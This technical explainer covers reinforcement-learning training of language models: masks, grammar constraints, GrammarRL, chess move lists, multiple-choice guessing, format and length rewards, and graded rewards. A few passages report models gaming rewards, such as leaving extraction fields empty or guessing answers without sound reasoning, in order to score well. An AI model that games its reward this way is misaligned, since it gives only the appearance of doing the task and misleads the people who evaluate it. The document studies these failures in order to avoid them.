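Sampling and training usually run in separate software, so a mask in the sampler doesn't automatically apply when the training program calculates probabilities. This matters because PPO and GRPO weight each token by a ratio, its probability under the current policy divided by its probability when sampled. Many programs sample a large batch of outputs and then make several updates from it, so the policy has changed by the second update. The ratio corrects for that change.

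Suppose the sampler records the masked probability of Billing, 0.25, while the training program calculates the unmasked one, 0.0001. The ratio of the second to the first is 0.0004 before the model has changed. Correct answers then count for 1/2,500 of what they should, which exactly cancels the benefit of the mask. Wrong labels have the same ratio, and PPO's clipping rule, which limits how much the ratio can affect an update, removes their gradient.

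The solution is to apply the same mask during sampling and training. *DeepSeek-V3.2* (2025), the technical report on a later DeepSeek model, describes a method for this called Keep Sampling Mask. DeepSeek samples with top-p or top-k truncation (top-k keeps a fixed number of the most likely tokens), which prevents very unlikely tokens from becoming training targets. The program saves the set of allowed tokens at each position and applies it to the current policy during training. DeepSeek reports that combining this method with top-p sampling kept the model's language consistent during reinforcement learning, but gives no figures for the effect.

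Li and colleagues use masks to address a subtler mismatch. Even without a mask, fast sampling software and precise training software give slightly different probabilities for the same model, because they round numbers and order calculations differently. If each logit can be off by at most $\epsilon$, the error in a token's log-probability is at most about $2\epsilon(1-p)$, where $p$ here is that token's probability. This bound approaches zero for near-certain tokens and $2\epsilon$ for rare ones. The errors on sampled rare tokens also tend to be overestimates, because the sampler is more likely to pick a token whose probability it has overestimated. These errors add up over an answer of thousands of tokens.

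The method blocks any token whose probability is less than about 2.3 millionths of the most likely token's, in both sampling and training. In the customer-message example, "Sure" has a probability of 0.6, so the cutoff is about 0.0000014. "Billing" is well above the cutoff, but 100,000 nonsense tokens sharing 1% of the probability have only 0.0000001 each and are blocked. Blocking them removes a source of numerical error but leaves the success probability almost unchanged.

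Li and colleagues tested the method on Qwen3-14B-Base with mathematics problems and answers of up to 16,384 tokens. Training with plain RLOO soon collapsed, while the run with the mask remained stable. When they combined the mask with another correction for the mismatch, the model's score on AIME 2025 was 26.55% above plain RLOO's best. Plain RLOO is a weak baseline here because it collapsed, so the result is better evidence of stability than of how much a mask improves a run that is already stable.

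They also prove that, for rewards between 0 and 1, a mask changes the training objective (the average reward) by at most $T(1-Z_{\min})$, where $T$ is the number of tokens and $Z_{\min}$ is the smallest total probability the mask ever leaves. For their mask, the limit per token is close to zero. For the four-label mask, the limit on the first token is 0.9996, so the theorem allows almost any difference in average reward. The four-label mask changes the task to choosing among labels, and success at that doesn't imply success without the mask.

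### How grammar masks distort whole answers

Many tasks need longer structured answers, such as JSON or a database query. A grammar, a set of rules defining every valid answer, can supply a mask for each step. After each token, the program works out which tokens could still lead to a valid answer and blocks the others. This guarantees that the finished answer is valid, but the mask can make the model produce a different answer from the one to which it assigns the highest probability.

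Suppose that Returns takes two tokens, "Return" and "s", and that the company has just two labels, Returns and Billing. The model gives "Return" a probability of 0.3 as the first token, because it often opens with advice such as "Return the parcel within 30 days". After "Return", it gives "s" a probability of only 0.001. It gives "Billing" 0.03, followed by the end marker with probability 0.9. (For simplicity, assume that the model always stops after "Returns".)

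| Answer | Probability without the mask | Share of valid answers | Probability with the token-by-token mask |
|---|---|---|---|
| Returns | 0.3 × 0.001 = 0.0003 | 1.1% | 0.3/0.33 = 91% |
| Billing | 0.03 × 0.9 = 0.027 | 98.9% | 0.03/0.33 = 9% |

If the model wrote freely and the company kept only valid answers, 98.9% of them would be Billing. With the mask, 91% of the model's answers are Returns. The mask allows "Return" to be sampled without accounting for how unlikely "s" is to follow it. After "Return", "s" is the only token allowed, so its probability becomes 1.

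The masked probability of a complete answer is its ordinary probability divided by the product of the $Z$ values at each token. Answers that pass through unlikely tokens have small $Z$ values, so masking boosts them the most. If every label is a single token and the model reliably stops after it, all the labels share the same $Z$ and masking causes no distortion. With only a few possible answers, a program can also avoid distortion by calculating the probability of each complete answer and rescaling those probabilities, but this is impractical for a grammar with millions of valid answers.

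### GrammarRL

Reinforcement learning can teach a model to avoid these traps. Tuccio, Furnari and colleagues (2026), in *GrammarRL*, trained Llama models with about 1, 3 and 8 billion parameters on three tasks, with a grammar mask active during both sampling and testing:

- translating English sentences into glosses, written words that stand for the signs of a sign language, from a list of 16,120 terms
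- classifying the abstracts of scientific papers by domain and area, as JSON
- extracting the names of people, organisations, places and other entities from sentences, as JSON

The method uses no correct answers as training targets, although the prompts included between one and 20 worked examples. Its reward comes from a frozen copy of the starting model, in two parts:

$$R_{\text{direct}} = \frac{1}{|y|}\log \pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x), \qquad R_{\text{reverse}} = \frac{1}{|x|}\log \pi_{\text{ref}}(x \mid y)$$

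The direct reward is high if the frozen model assigns a high probability to the output $y$ given the input $x$. The reverse reward measures how well the frozen model predicts the input from the output, so an output that leaves out information scores badly. The vertical bars give the length in tokens, and dividing by this length stops long texts from scoring worse just because they are long. The program then divides each reward by its typical standard deviation within a group and averages the two.

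For each input, the model generates three outputs by sampling and one by beam search, which follows several promising partial answers at once and keeps the most probable. An RLOO update then compares the four outputs. Training took about 5 to 18 hours on a single H100 GPU, and the model would need retraining if the grammar changed.

In the table, "greedy" means always taking the most likely allowed token, which is also how the researchers tested the trained models. Gloss scores are BLEU, which measures overlap with a reference translation, and the others are F1 scores. Both have a maximum of 1, and higher is better.

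| Task | Model | Untrained, greedy | Untrained, beam search | Direct reward only | Reverse reward only | Both rewards |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Glosses | 1B | 0.342 | 0.390 | 0.456 | 0.554 | 0.570 |
| Glosses | 3B | 0.628 | 0.663 | 0.648 | 0.685 | 0.686 |
| Glosses | 8B | 0.611 | 0.632 | 0.681 | 0.744 | 0.754 |
| Abstracts | 1B | 0.384 | 0.385 | 0.288 | 0.309 | 0.394 |
| Abstracts | 3B | 0.442 | 0.457 | 0.437 | 0.526 | 0.492 |
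| Abstracts | 8B | 0.478 | 0.512 | 0.513 | 0.622 | 0.560 |
| Names | 1B | 0.435 | 0.590 | 0.597 | 0.548 | 0.578 |
| Names | 3B | 0.681 | 0.819 | 0.787 | 0.773 | 0.812 |
| Names | 8B | 0.752 | 0.857 | 0.861 | 0.597 | 0.787 |

Models trained with both rewards scored higher than the untrained models' greedy answers in all nine cases, by an average of 9.8 points (one point is 0.01). On the naming task, however, the untrained model with beam search beat the trained one at every size, by 7 points for the largest model. Tuccio and colleagues trained each version only once, so the smaller differences could be chance variation between runs.

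For the smallest model, they also tried methods that draw ten outputs and reweight or rerank them to undo the distortion. The best scored 0.442 on the abstracts, compared with 0.400 for GrammarRL on the same test sets, but all scored far below GrammarRL on glosses. These methods require about ten times as much generation per answer, whereas GrammarRL requires extra computation only during training.

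### Failures with a single reward

Either reward alone could leave the model worse than before training. With only the direct reward, the smallest model wrongly left 23.7% of name fields empty, up from 8.6% before training. An empty field is always valid under the grammar and often likely, so the model can earn a good direct reward while extracting nothing. The equivalent in the gloss task was a generic term, "X", which appeared 115 times per 2,000 test sentences under the direct reward and 51 times under the reverse reward.

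The reverse reward cut empty name fields to 2.1%, but the F1 score was lower than with the direct reward, probably because the model filled fields that should have stayed empty or filled them with the wrong text. For the largest model, the score on names fell from 0.752 to 0.597. In the gloss task, the faulty term "THERE-DESC" appeared 140 times under the reverse reward, compared with 33 under the direct reward. The model produces this term by starting with an ordinary "THERE" and then adding an unlikely ending that the grammar allows.

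One test sentence shows why neither the grammar nor likelihood is enough to ensure a correct translation. The untrained model chose "THE" as its first token, with probability 0.82. The grammar then allowed only terms beginning with those letters, so the model had to complete "THEREFORE-DESC" using tokens to which it had assigned almost zero probability. Beam search avoided this error but replaced three important words with "X". The frozen model gave that output a direct reward of −1.02, close to the −0.98 for the correct translation, but its BLEU score was only 11 out of 100. Its reverse reward was by far the lowest of the outputs compared. After training with both rewards, the model avoided the first error and kept the details, with a BLEU score of 80.

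The best balance between the two rewards depended on the task. For the smallest model, a reverse-reward weight of 0.25 worked best for abstracts and names, and 0.75 worked best for glosses. More searching during training didn't always help. Widening the beam from three candidates to ten lowered the gloss score from 0.570 to 0.470.

### Training on probabilities without the mask

GrammarRL samples with the grammar mask but calculates the probabilities in the rewards and the training loss without it. Tuccio and colleagues chose this because rescaling after masking can give a valid answer a high probability even if the model assigns almost none to some of its tokens without the mask. This works as intended in the rewards, where an answer containing "THEREFORE-DESC" gets a low direct reward.

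The mask also affects the loss. The unmasked gradient equals the masked gradient plus $\nabla_\theta \log Z$, the direction that raises the total probability of valid tokens. With the unmasked gradient, a correct label for the billing message with an advantage of +1 lowers the logit of "Sure" by 0.6, just as a labelled example would, which seems to teach the model to answer with labels even without the mask. But a wrong label with an advantage of −1 raises that logit by 0.6.

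With RLOO or GRPO, the advantages in a group sum to zero and all the outputs start from the same prompt, so the changes to the logit of "Sure" at the first token cancel exactly. For single-token labels, the first update after sampling is therefore the same whether the loss uses masked or unmasked probabilities, and neither version directly teaches the model to stop writing prose.

A baseline is only guaranteed to leave the expected update unchanged if the outputs come from the same policy whose probabilities appear in the gradient. Here they come from the masked policy, and the baseline removes the part of the update that would teach the format. Without a baseline, and with a reward of 1 for a correct label and 0 otherwise, every correct label lowers the logit of "Sure" and no wrong label raises it.

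In longer answers, the changes cancel only where all the outputs in the group share the same preceding text. The loss raises the total probability of valid tokens after a beginning that appears only in the better outputs, and lowers it after one that appears only in the worse outputs. GrammarRL's models always use the grammar at test time, and rescaling then removes any direct effect of these changes.

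GrammarRL's penalty for moving away from the frozen model can make valid tokens less likely. The published loss adds $\beta(\log \pi_\theta(y \mid x) - \log \pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x))$ for each output, with $\beta = 0.02$. Differentiating this term directly gives a gradient of constant weight $\beta$ that lowers the probability of each sampled output. With ordinary sampling these gradients average out to zero, but when invalid tokens are blocked every sampled output is valid, so the gradients lower the total probability of valid tokens. In the customer-message example, each sampled label would raise the logit of "Sure" by 0.012.

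Huang and Ontañón tested the same combination of masked sampling and unmasked gradients in their game. The agents earned returns of 59.6, 40.0, 40.0 and 38.5 on the four maps, from smallest to largest, and on the smallest map they learned to cross to the other side for extra resources. However, the policy changed far more between updates than when both sampling and gradients were masked, and on the largest map the agents took 49% of the training time to solve the task, compared with 18% when both were masked. Tuccio and colleagues didn't compare the two kinds of loss, so GrammarRL's results don't show whether leaving the mask out of the loss helped.

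If the finished system will keep its mask, it is safer to use the mask in both sampling and training. If the model will have to answer without one, the company can sample labels with the mask, keep the correct ones and briefly train the model on them with supervised learning. For the billing message, about one sample in four would be correct, and each would teach the model both the right label and to answer with a label.

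## Narrowing the choices through the prompt and answer format

Unlike a mask, a prompt cannot guarantee a valid answer, but it works with any sampling software and does not alter the probabilities the model computes. Sampling and training therefore cannot differ in how they apply a mask. Invalid answers also remain possible, so the reward can train the model to avoid them.

Suppose a new prompt lists the four customer-message labels and raises the share of outputs that are labels from 0.04% to 20%. If a quarter of those labels are right, the success probability is 0.05, and about a third of groups of eight have mixed rewards, up from fewer than one in a thousand. A new prompt might not help this much, so the company would have to test the starting model again with it.

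### Lists of legal moves in chess

Chess suits this kind of restriction because a program can list every legal move and a chess engine can score each one. In *Can Large Language Models Develop Strategic Reasoning?*, Hwang, Lee and colleagues (2025) used GRPO to train Qwen2.5-3B, Qwen2.5-7B and Llama-3.1-8B on chess puzzles from Lichess. The prompt described the position and listed the legal moves. Without that list, the two larger models learned nothing meaningful.

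The notation of the listed moves also mattered. In standard notation, a queen move that gives checkmate might be "Qg7#", while UCI, the notation chess programs use, gives only the start and end squares, "g6g7". Training with UCI worked much worse. Hwang's team suspects this is because standard notation is more common in pre-training text. *VAM* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) points out that standard notation also marks checks and checkmates, which hints at the best move. A list of allowed answers can therefore give away part of the solution. One of the published prompts, for example, lists "Qg7#", and the trained model chose it.

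Even with the list, the models solved only about 25–30% of the puzzles, compared with 66.5% for chess models rated 1800 Elo. Training the models first on 1,000 worked analyses from OpenAI's o3 model didn't raise this limit. Hwang and colleagues think the models started with too little knowledge of chess. Given a position and up to five moves, none of the six models they tested ever wrote down the resulting position correctly.

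### Verbalized Action Masking

A list of legal moves doesn't stop a model from choosing the same move eight times, which leaves GRPO with nothing to compare. Verbalized Action Masking (VAM), which Zhang and colleagues introduced in February 2026, deals with this by shortening the list:

1. The prompt gives the position, the legal moves and a list of allowed moves, which can start as the full legal list.
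2. The model writes its reasoning and then one move between fixed tags. A move outside the allowed list, or an answer the program can't read, earns a fixed penalty.
3. If none of the eight sampled outputs contains the best allowed move, the program deletes the valid moves the model has just tried and samples eight more outputs from the new prompt.
4. The process stops when the model samples the best move, or after four rounds.

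Each round counts as a separate GRPO group because its prompt differs from those of the other rounds. The prompt includes the shortened list, so the model's outputs are ordinary samples for that prompt.

In the earlier example, the model answers only in labels but strongly prefers Delivery, so eight outputs for the billing message miss Billing 92% of the time. Usually all eight are Delivery, and the program removes that label from the list. If the model then divides its probability equally among the three remaining labels, the next eight outputs include Billing 96% of the time. A real model may not redistribute its probability so evenly, and might keep answering Delivery despite the penalty. If only Billing remains on the list, every valid answer earns the same reward and the prompt reveals the answer.

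The program needs the best answer to determine when to stop, so for the customer messages the company could train directly on the labels instead. Pruning is more useful when the model must reason before it answers.

### Three ways to score a move

Zhang and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct and Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, using UCI notation and a fixed set of 100,000 positions for the puzzle experiments. The chess engine Stockfish estimated the chances of a win, a draw and a loss after each legal move, and the researchers turned these estimates into three alternative rewards. The expected score is the chance of a win plus half the chance of a draw. The win rate is the chance of a win alone. The rank reward falls in equal steps from 1 for the best move to 0 for the worst.

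The table applies them to three moves in an invented position with 31 legal moves.

| Move | Win / draw / loss | Expected score | Win rate | Rank reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Best | 60% / 30% / 10% | 0.75 | 0.60 | 1.00 |
| Second | 50% / 48% / 2% | 0.74 | 0.50 | 0.97 |
| Third | 5% / 15% / 80% | 0.125 | 0.05 | 0.93 |

With the rank reward, the step from a good move to a blunder is no larger than the step between two good moves. The win rate is the same for a move that saves a draw and one that loses, if neither can win. Plain GRPO learned best with the expected score, so Zhang and colleagues also used that reward for VAM. The choice may matter less in other settings. Hwang and colleagues found that a predicted win probability and a rank reward led to similar final accuracy, although Llama did better with the win probability throughout training.

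### Results against GRPO and supervised training

On 10,000 unseen puzzles, VAM chose the solution move more often than GRPO at both model sizes, with the same sampling budget. The 3-billion-parameter model trained with VAM also beat the 7-billion-parameter model trained with GRPO. Zhang and colleagues present these results as learning curves without exact figures. VAM's prompt also gave more advice on how to think than GRPO's and described the allowed moves as a shortlist of "often-promising" candidates, so pruning may not account for the whole gain.

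VAM also made smaller errors than GRPO in full games against Stockfish at its lowest skill setting. This is weaker evidence for pruning, because the VAM models were trained on positions from games against Stockfish, and the listed training settings include no such opponent for GRPO. The source of the positions mattered, as VAM models trained on positions from games played better games than those trained on the fixed set, which were better at puzzles.

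Both methods beat supervised training on unseen puzzles and in full games. This doesn't necessarily contradict the case for labelled examples, because the supervised models didn't train on all the labels. For each of the 100,000 positions, the researchers sampled eight answers from the model and kept those that ended in the solution move. This left 45,806 examples for the smaller model (5.73% of its answers) and 71,181 for the larger one (8.90%). The training data therefore left out every position where the model never found the solution, which is where it most needed labels.

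Some of the examples probably contained bad reasoning too. With 30 legal moves, a random choice matches the solution 3.3% of the time, which isn't far below 5.73%.

Hwang and colleagues trained some models directly on the best moves, and these also did worse than the models rewarded with move-by-move scores. But the supervised models saw only one good move for each of about 19,200 positions, while the scores came from a 270-million-parameter network trained on 15 billion position-and-move pairs labelled by Stockfish. That network solves 95.4% of Lichess puzzles, so enough labels can teach a model to play chess very well. The weak supervised results show that a model trained on few labels, or only on its own successes, may generalise poorly to new positions.

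### The cost of guessing

If the answer is one of $k$ options, a random guess is right $1/k$ of the time. Guessing produces groups of sampled outputs with both right and wrong answers, but many of the right answers then come from unsound reasoning. For example, if 10% of a model's outputs contain sound reasoning and always reach the right answer, and the rest are guesses among four options, then 22.5% of all outputs are correct guesses, more than twice the share with sound reasoning.

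| Options | Blind guess succeeds | Mixed groups of eight if every output guesses | Share of rewarded outputs that guessed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 50% | 99.2% | 82% |
| 4 | 25% | 90.0% | 69% |
| 10 | 10% | 57.0% | 47% |

Training can still work because sound reasoning earns an average reward of 1, compared with $1/k$ for guessing. The gap is 0.5 with two options and 0.9 with ten. Guessing shrinks this gap and adds noise. If no output reasons soundly, the rewards can teach the model which option to choose for a particular question, but there is no sound reasoning to reinforce. A high share of mixed groups is then misleading. Hwang and colleagues asked instruction-tuned models to choose between two chess moves, and the models picked the better one only 52–54% of the time, little better than guessing.

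Guessing matters less for the customer messages, because the company needs only the label and a model that answers with a single token writes no reasoning that guessing could corrupt.

Models can also find the right option by eliminating obviously wrong ones. Guo, Ge and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking Multiple-Choice Questions for RLVR*, include both routes in a formula for the chance that an output with flawed reasoning is correct:

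$$\Pr(\text{correct} \mid \text{flawed reasoning}) = (1-\lambda)\,s + \frac{\lambda}{n}$$

Here $n$ is the number of options, $\lambda$ is the weight of random guessing, and $s$ is the model's preference for the right option despite its flawed reasoning. Adding options reduces the second term, and making the wrong options more tempting reduces $s$.

A language model judged the reasoning in sampled answers, and people checked its judgements. The share of answers that were correct despite flawed reasoning fell from 24.1% with two options to 9.5% with ten. In a separate test, replacing weak wrong options with stronger ones cut this share from 26.0% to 11.0%.

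More options didn't always produce a better model. Guo and colleagues trained Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen2-7B on questions with two to ten options and found that accuracy was highest when training and test questions had the same number. On ten-option test questions, Llama scored 58.6% after training with ten options and 52.4% after training with two. More plausible wrong options also helped. When each training question had a single wrong option, Qwen2 scored 47.0% if that option was the one the model was most likely to choose and 39.9% if it was the least likely. With implausible wrong options, the models soon answered many questions correctly every time, and their reasoning became shorter.

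### Dropping or converting multiple-choice questions

Several developers avoid the problem by removing such questions. *Kimi k1.5* (2025), a technical report on a model from the Chinese company Moonshot AI, describes excluding multiple-choice, true/false and proof questions from reinforcement learning. The developers also asked a model to guess the answers to other questions without reasoning, and dropped any question it got right within eight attempts. Random guessing would get 90% of four-option questions right within eight attempts. *Big-Math* (2025) describes using text patterns and a language model to detect multiple-choice questions in a mathematics dataset for reinforcement learning, with separate checks for true/false and yes/no questions.

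Others rewrite the questions. *FEVO* (2025), on training models for finance, turns multiple-choice questions into open-ended ones, sometimes making several from one question's options. After filtering, 32,000 questions remained. Some questions, such as those that begin "Which of the following", don't convert easily.

Guo and colleagues argue that conversion discards useful wrong answers. They instead have a language model write new wrong options over seven rounds, and keep the ones that the model in training most often chooses by mistake. Averaged over five medical tests, Qwen2 scored 42.6% with the improved options, 40.9% with the original ones and between 40.4% and 40.9% with three kinds of conversion. For Llama, the figures were 51.9%, 49.4% and 50.5–50.9%. Four of the five tests were themselves multiple-choice, which favours training in that format. On the fifth, which requires short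 answers, Llama did slightly better after conversion. The method also needs a check for "wrong" options that are right, because for 222 of 5,000 questions the generator produced an option equivalent to the correct answer, such as "thiamine" for "vitamin B1".

Multiple choice can also make a reward possible for open-ended tasks, which have no single correct answer to check against. *Extending RLVR to Open-Ended Tasks via Verifiable Multiple-Choice Reformulation* (2025) gives the model two responses to such a task and asks which is better. A program can check the choice, although a random guess is right half the time. Preliminary experiments showed substantial gains on open-ended tasks.

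### Strict formats and weak models

Fixed answer tags or a box around the final answer make an output easy to check. A penalty for leaving them out can harm training if the model rarely uses them at the start. In *SimpleRL-Zoo*, Zeng, Huang and colleagues (2025) trained models on school and competition mathematics without a supervised phase after pre-training. They compared a reward for correctness alone with one that also gave −1 to any response without the required box. With the penalty, Llama-3.1-8B wrote longer and longer responses without becoming more accurate, and training collapsed. Qwen2.5-7B followed the format from the start, but its accuracy fell later in training and its reasoning became much shorter.

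The penalty for unboxed answers can discourage correct ones. Suppose that in a group of eight outputs, one is correct but unboxed, one is wrong but boxed, and six are wrong and unboxed. If only correctness counts, the correct output has an advantage of +2.65 and the other seven have −0.38 each. With the penalty, the boxed wrong answer scores 0 and every unboxed output scores −1, so the boxed wrong answer has the +2.65 advantage and the correct one has −0.38.

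Zeng and colleagues recommend keeping answers checkable but giving the model some freedom in how it writes them. They also used simpler prompts for the weaker models because complex ones often made training unstable. With the correctness reward and these prompts, Llama's average score on their mathematics tests rose from 10.6% to 22.0%.

*Open-Reasoner-Zero* (2025) describes a run in which tags caused no such trouble. The checking program read only the text between the answer tags, so an untagged answer scored 0, but the reward had no separate term for format. The base model often used the tags correctly from the start because of the prompt, and it soon learned to use them reliably. The parse rate before training is therefore a good guide to how strict the checker can be. (Small bonuses for correct format bring their own risks, which depend on their weight.)

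### Length limits

A length limit caps the compute used for each output but doesn't make a right answer more likely. If the company stops the customer-message model after one token, the model outputs "Sure" instead of a paragraph, and Billing still has a probability of 0.0001. Sampling 10,000 outputs would take much less compute, though.

For reasoning tasks, the length limit has to leave room for the answer. In experiments by Zeng and colleagues, the share of outputs that hit the limit stayed below 5% for most models. It was high for Mistral-7B, whose long outputs were gibberish in several languages.

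A softer restriction adjusts the reward for length. *Kimi k1.5* compares the outputs sampled for one problem and gives each a value

$$\lambda = 0.5 - \frac{\text{length} - \text{shortest}}{\text{longest} - \text{shortest}}$$

A correct output receives $\lambda$, which runs from 0.5 for the shortest output to −0.5 for the longest. (This $\lambda$ is unrelated to the guessing weight.) A wrong output receives $\lambda$ only when $\lambda$ is negative, so it can lose reward for being long but can't gain any for being short. The program multiplies the resulting value by a weight and adds it to the correctness reward.

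The developers found that the length penalty could slow early training, so they started without it and added it later. One likely reason is that when no answer in a group is correct, the rewards differ only by length, so the model learns to write less before it has learned to solve the problem.

### Free reasoning with a constrained answer

A format that allows only the final answer stops the model from writing out its reasoning first. *CRANE* (Banerjee, Suresh and colleagues, 2025) proves that this limits what a model can compute. If the set of valid answers is finite and the model must start its answer immediately, it has only a fixed number of processing steps, however long the problem is. Under standard assumptions in complexity theory, no such model can always tell whether a route exists between two points in a network of one-way links. A model that can write out intermediate steps can,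 in principle, carry out any step-by-step computation.

The CRANE method lets the model reason freely until it writes a start marker, then applies a grammar mask until the end marker. The table shows the percentage of correct answers on GSM-Symbolic, a set of school mathematics problems whose answers are formulas.

| Model | Answer only, no mask | Answer only, mask | Reasoning, no mask | CRANE |
|---|---|---|---|---|
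| Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct | 21 | 22 | 26 | 31 |
| Qwen2.5-Math-7B-Instruct | 27 | 29 | 29 | 38 |
| Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct | 21 | 26 | 30 | 33 |
| Qwen2.5-Coder-14B-Instruct | 42 | 42 | 42 | 45 |
| QwQ-32B | 37 | 38 | 43 | 46 |

The first two columns show that the mask itself did little harm. Adding it to answer-only prompts lowered scores by at most one percentage point across all nine models. The harm came from the strict format, which removed the reasoning. CRANE did best on every model, partly because it corrected formulas that free reasoning had left unreadable.

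On FOLIO, a set of logic problems, the ordinary grammar already allowed reasoning in comments. The masked models beat unmasked reasoning in all three cases, and CRANE did better still, scoring 46.3% with Llama compared with 39.4% for the ordinary grammar. Banerjee and colleagues tested only models that were already trained, so their results don't show how the method would affect reinforcement learning. They also capped outputs at 600 or 800 tokens, which is very short for reasoning models such as QwQ-32B.

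If customer messages were hard enough to need reasoning, the same arrangement could work in training. The model would reason in prose, write the start marker and then choose one of the four labels under the mask. Because the mask applies only after the marker, the program could insert the marker if the reasoning reaches a set length without one. The training loss should then leave out the inserted marker, because the model didn't generate it.

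## Giving graded credit for partly correct outputs

Even with a clear prompt or a mask, a model may almost never get a long task completely right. A graded reward gives credit for partial success, so failed outputs can earn different scores and the update can favor the higher-scoring ones. This helps only if the model's current outputs earn different scores.

Suppose the company removes the mask and gives the customer-message model a reward of 1 for the correct label, 0.2 for a wrong label and 0 for prose. The four labels have a combined probability of 0.0004, so about one in 313 groups of eight outputs contains a label, and about one in 1,250 contains the correct label. The reward standard deviation barely rises, from 0.0100 to 0.0106, because the model almost never writes the wrong labels that now earn partial credit.

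A better graded reward would give different scores to different prose replies. For example, the company could give 0.2 to any reply that names the right label and no other. If 10% of replies do this ("Sure, this looks like a billing problem"), the standard deviation of the scores is about 0.06, and 57% of groups of eight contain different scores. Training would make such replies more common, but they would still be prose, so the company would need to add further grades, such as more credit for fewer extra words. For a task this short, using a few labelled examples is much simpler. Graded rewards are more useful for long answers that nobody has written out.

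The company can compare candidate rewards on the outputs it saved when testing the starting model. For each candidate, it should calculate the standard deviation of rewards per prompt and the share of groups whose outputs receive different scores. Someone should also read the highest-scoring failures, because a reward for polite wording would also vary between outputs but wouldn't bring the model closer to the right answer.

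| Graded reward | What earns credit | When the scores stop varying |
|---|---|---|
| Share of fields or tests | Each part that is right | Every output fails the same parts |
| Overlap with a reference | Shared words or shared area | No output overlaps the reference |
| Edit distance | Similar spelling | All outputs are equally far from the target |
| Steps completed | Each correct step | Every output stops at the same step |
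| Learned score | Quality as a trained model predicts it | The likely outputs all get nearly the same score |
| Progress | A rise in another model's chance of success | The other model always succeeds or always fails |

### Fields, tests and checklists

The simplest graded reward is the share of parts that are right. Suppose a model has to extract five fields from a document and gets each one right 30% of the time, independently of the others. Only 0.24% of outputs have all five right, so 1.9% of groups of eight outputs contain a fully correct one. If the reward is the share of correct fields, more than 99.9% of groups contain different scores.

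The parts of an output are rarely independent in practice. A program that doesn't run fails all its unit tests at once, so if none of the model's programs run, rewarding the number of tests passed is no better than a pass-or-fail reward. In that case, giving separate credit for code that runs would help more than adding tests.

*Soft-SVeRL* (Dash, Clavier and colleagues, 2026) extends this idea to instructions that no program can check. A language model turns each prompt into a checklist, and a grading model judges each item separately. If a user asks for an answer in three bullet points that names Paris and avoids the word "travel", a response that meets two of these three requirements earns 2/3. Training on these learned judgements alone raised scores on the instruction-following test IFEval by up to 11.1 points.

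Averaging several judgements also reduces the effect of grading errors. If the errors are independent, the variance of the average over $K$ items is at most $1/(4K)$, compared with up to 1/4 for one overall judgement. However, averaging introduces a bias, because incomplete responses earn credit that they would not get under a strict test.

Dash and colleagues prove when the first effect outweighs the second. Suppose the grader judges each item correctly 95% of the time. For a response that meets two of three requirements, the checklist is guaranteed to give the more accurate update only if a single overall judgement would wrongly approve that response more than about half the time. For a response that meets one of five requirements, the threshold is about 10%. "Accurate" here means close to the update from a perfect pass-or-fail score, so the theorem leaves out the main benefit of partial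 credit, which is that the model can still learn when every output fails.

### Learned scores that rank well but teach slowly

A reward model that scores whole answers gives a graded reward for almost any task. Developers usually judge such a model by its accuracy, the share of answer pairs it ranks in the right order. *What Makes a Reward Model a Good Teacher?* (Razin, Wang and colleagues, 2025) shows that accuracy isn't enough, because it doesn't measure how far apart the scores are. A model that scores two likely answers 0.500 and 0.501 can rank them correctly and still give almost no gradient.

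The earlier bound linking the gradient to reward standard deviation leads to a lower bound on training time. The time needed to raise the average reward by a fixed amount grows at least in proportion to the reward variance to the power −1/3, so cutting the variance to an eighth doubles the minimum time.

To test this, they trained Pythia-2.8B, a small language model, with several reward models. A strong existing reward model served as the "true" reward, standing in for human preferences. They trained five others on different mixtures of answers from Pythia and from other models. A further version of the true reward kept its rankings but moved its scores closer together. The table includes the two extreme mixtures.

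| Reward | Variance on Pythia's answers | Accuracy on Pythia's answers | Accuracy on other models' answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trained on Pythia's answers | 0.630 | 66.0% | 63.0% |
| Trained on other models' answers | 0.314 | 58.7% | 76.2% |
| True reward | 0.256 | 100% | 100% |
| True reward, squeezed | 0.111 | 100% | 100% |

The squeezed version raised the true reward much more slowly than the less accurate models did. For the first couple of passes through the data, training on one learned model worked better than training on the true reward. After one pass, improvement in the true reward had a correlation of 0.83 with reward variance and −0.28 with accuracy on Pythia's own answers. The correlation was highest, at 0.94, with an average of variance and overall accuracy. These figures come from only a handful of reward models, and including the squeezed one makes accuracy look worse than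 it usually would.

Accuracy matters more in longer runs, where the true reward stopped rising sooner with the learned reward models and could fall. In a second experiment with four public reward models, training with the highest-variance one increased the scores it gave the most, but because it was inaccurate, the true reward didn't rise to match. The best reward model also differed between starting models, which is a reason to test a reward model on outputs from the model it will train.

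Multiplying every score by ten raises the variance without adding information, so Razin and colleagues put all rewards on the same scale before comparing them. GRPO does something similar within each group when it divides by the standard deviation. This enlarges small differences, but also the grader's errors. If two answers truly differ by 0.001 and the grader's random error is 0.01, the advantages mostly reflect the error.

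### Distance to a target

When there is a reference answer, the reward can measure how close the output is to it. Verma's book covers two such measures, F1 and box overlap. F1 here balances the share of the output's words found in the reference against the share of the reference's words found in the output. Box overlap, used for locating objects in images, is the area two boxes share divided by the area they cover together. It is zero for any two boxes that don't touch, however near they are, so it can't guide a model whose boxes all miss. Verma recommends supervised training first, then partial credit if the reward stays at zero.

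Edit distance, also called Levenshtein distance, is the smallest number of single-character insertions, deletions and substitutions that turn one text into another. Clay and colleagues used it for the film quote described earlier, with the reward

$$r = \max\left(0,\; 1 - \frac{D}{n}\right)$$

where $D$ is the edit distance between the output and the target and $n$ is the length of the longer text. A copy of the 68-character quote with one wrong letter scores 0.985.

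Edit distance would be a poor reward for the customer messages because it measures spelling, not meaning. With Billing as the target, "Filling" scores 0.86, while Returns and Account score 0.14, the same as "Hi".

The table compares this reward with the sparse one for the original models, as the percentage of 10,000 outputs that contained the quote.

| Model | Before | After sparse reward | After edit distance |
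|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2-7B | 3.52% | 99.9% | over 98% |
| Qwen3-1.7B | 0.48% | 10.0% | 48.8% |
| Qwen2-1.5B | 0.31% | 0.71% | 7.0% |
| Qwen3-8B | 0.00% | 0.00% | 0.00% |

Qwen3-1.7B improved most clearly, from about 0.5% to nearly 50%. Qwen2-1.5B started slightly lower but reached only 7%. Qwen3-8B, the largest model, did not learn with either reward, and neither did any of the versions trained to avoid the quote. One possible reason is that unrelated English sentences all have roughly the same edit distance to the quote, so the scores hardly vary until an output contains part of it.

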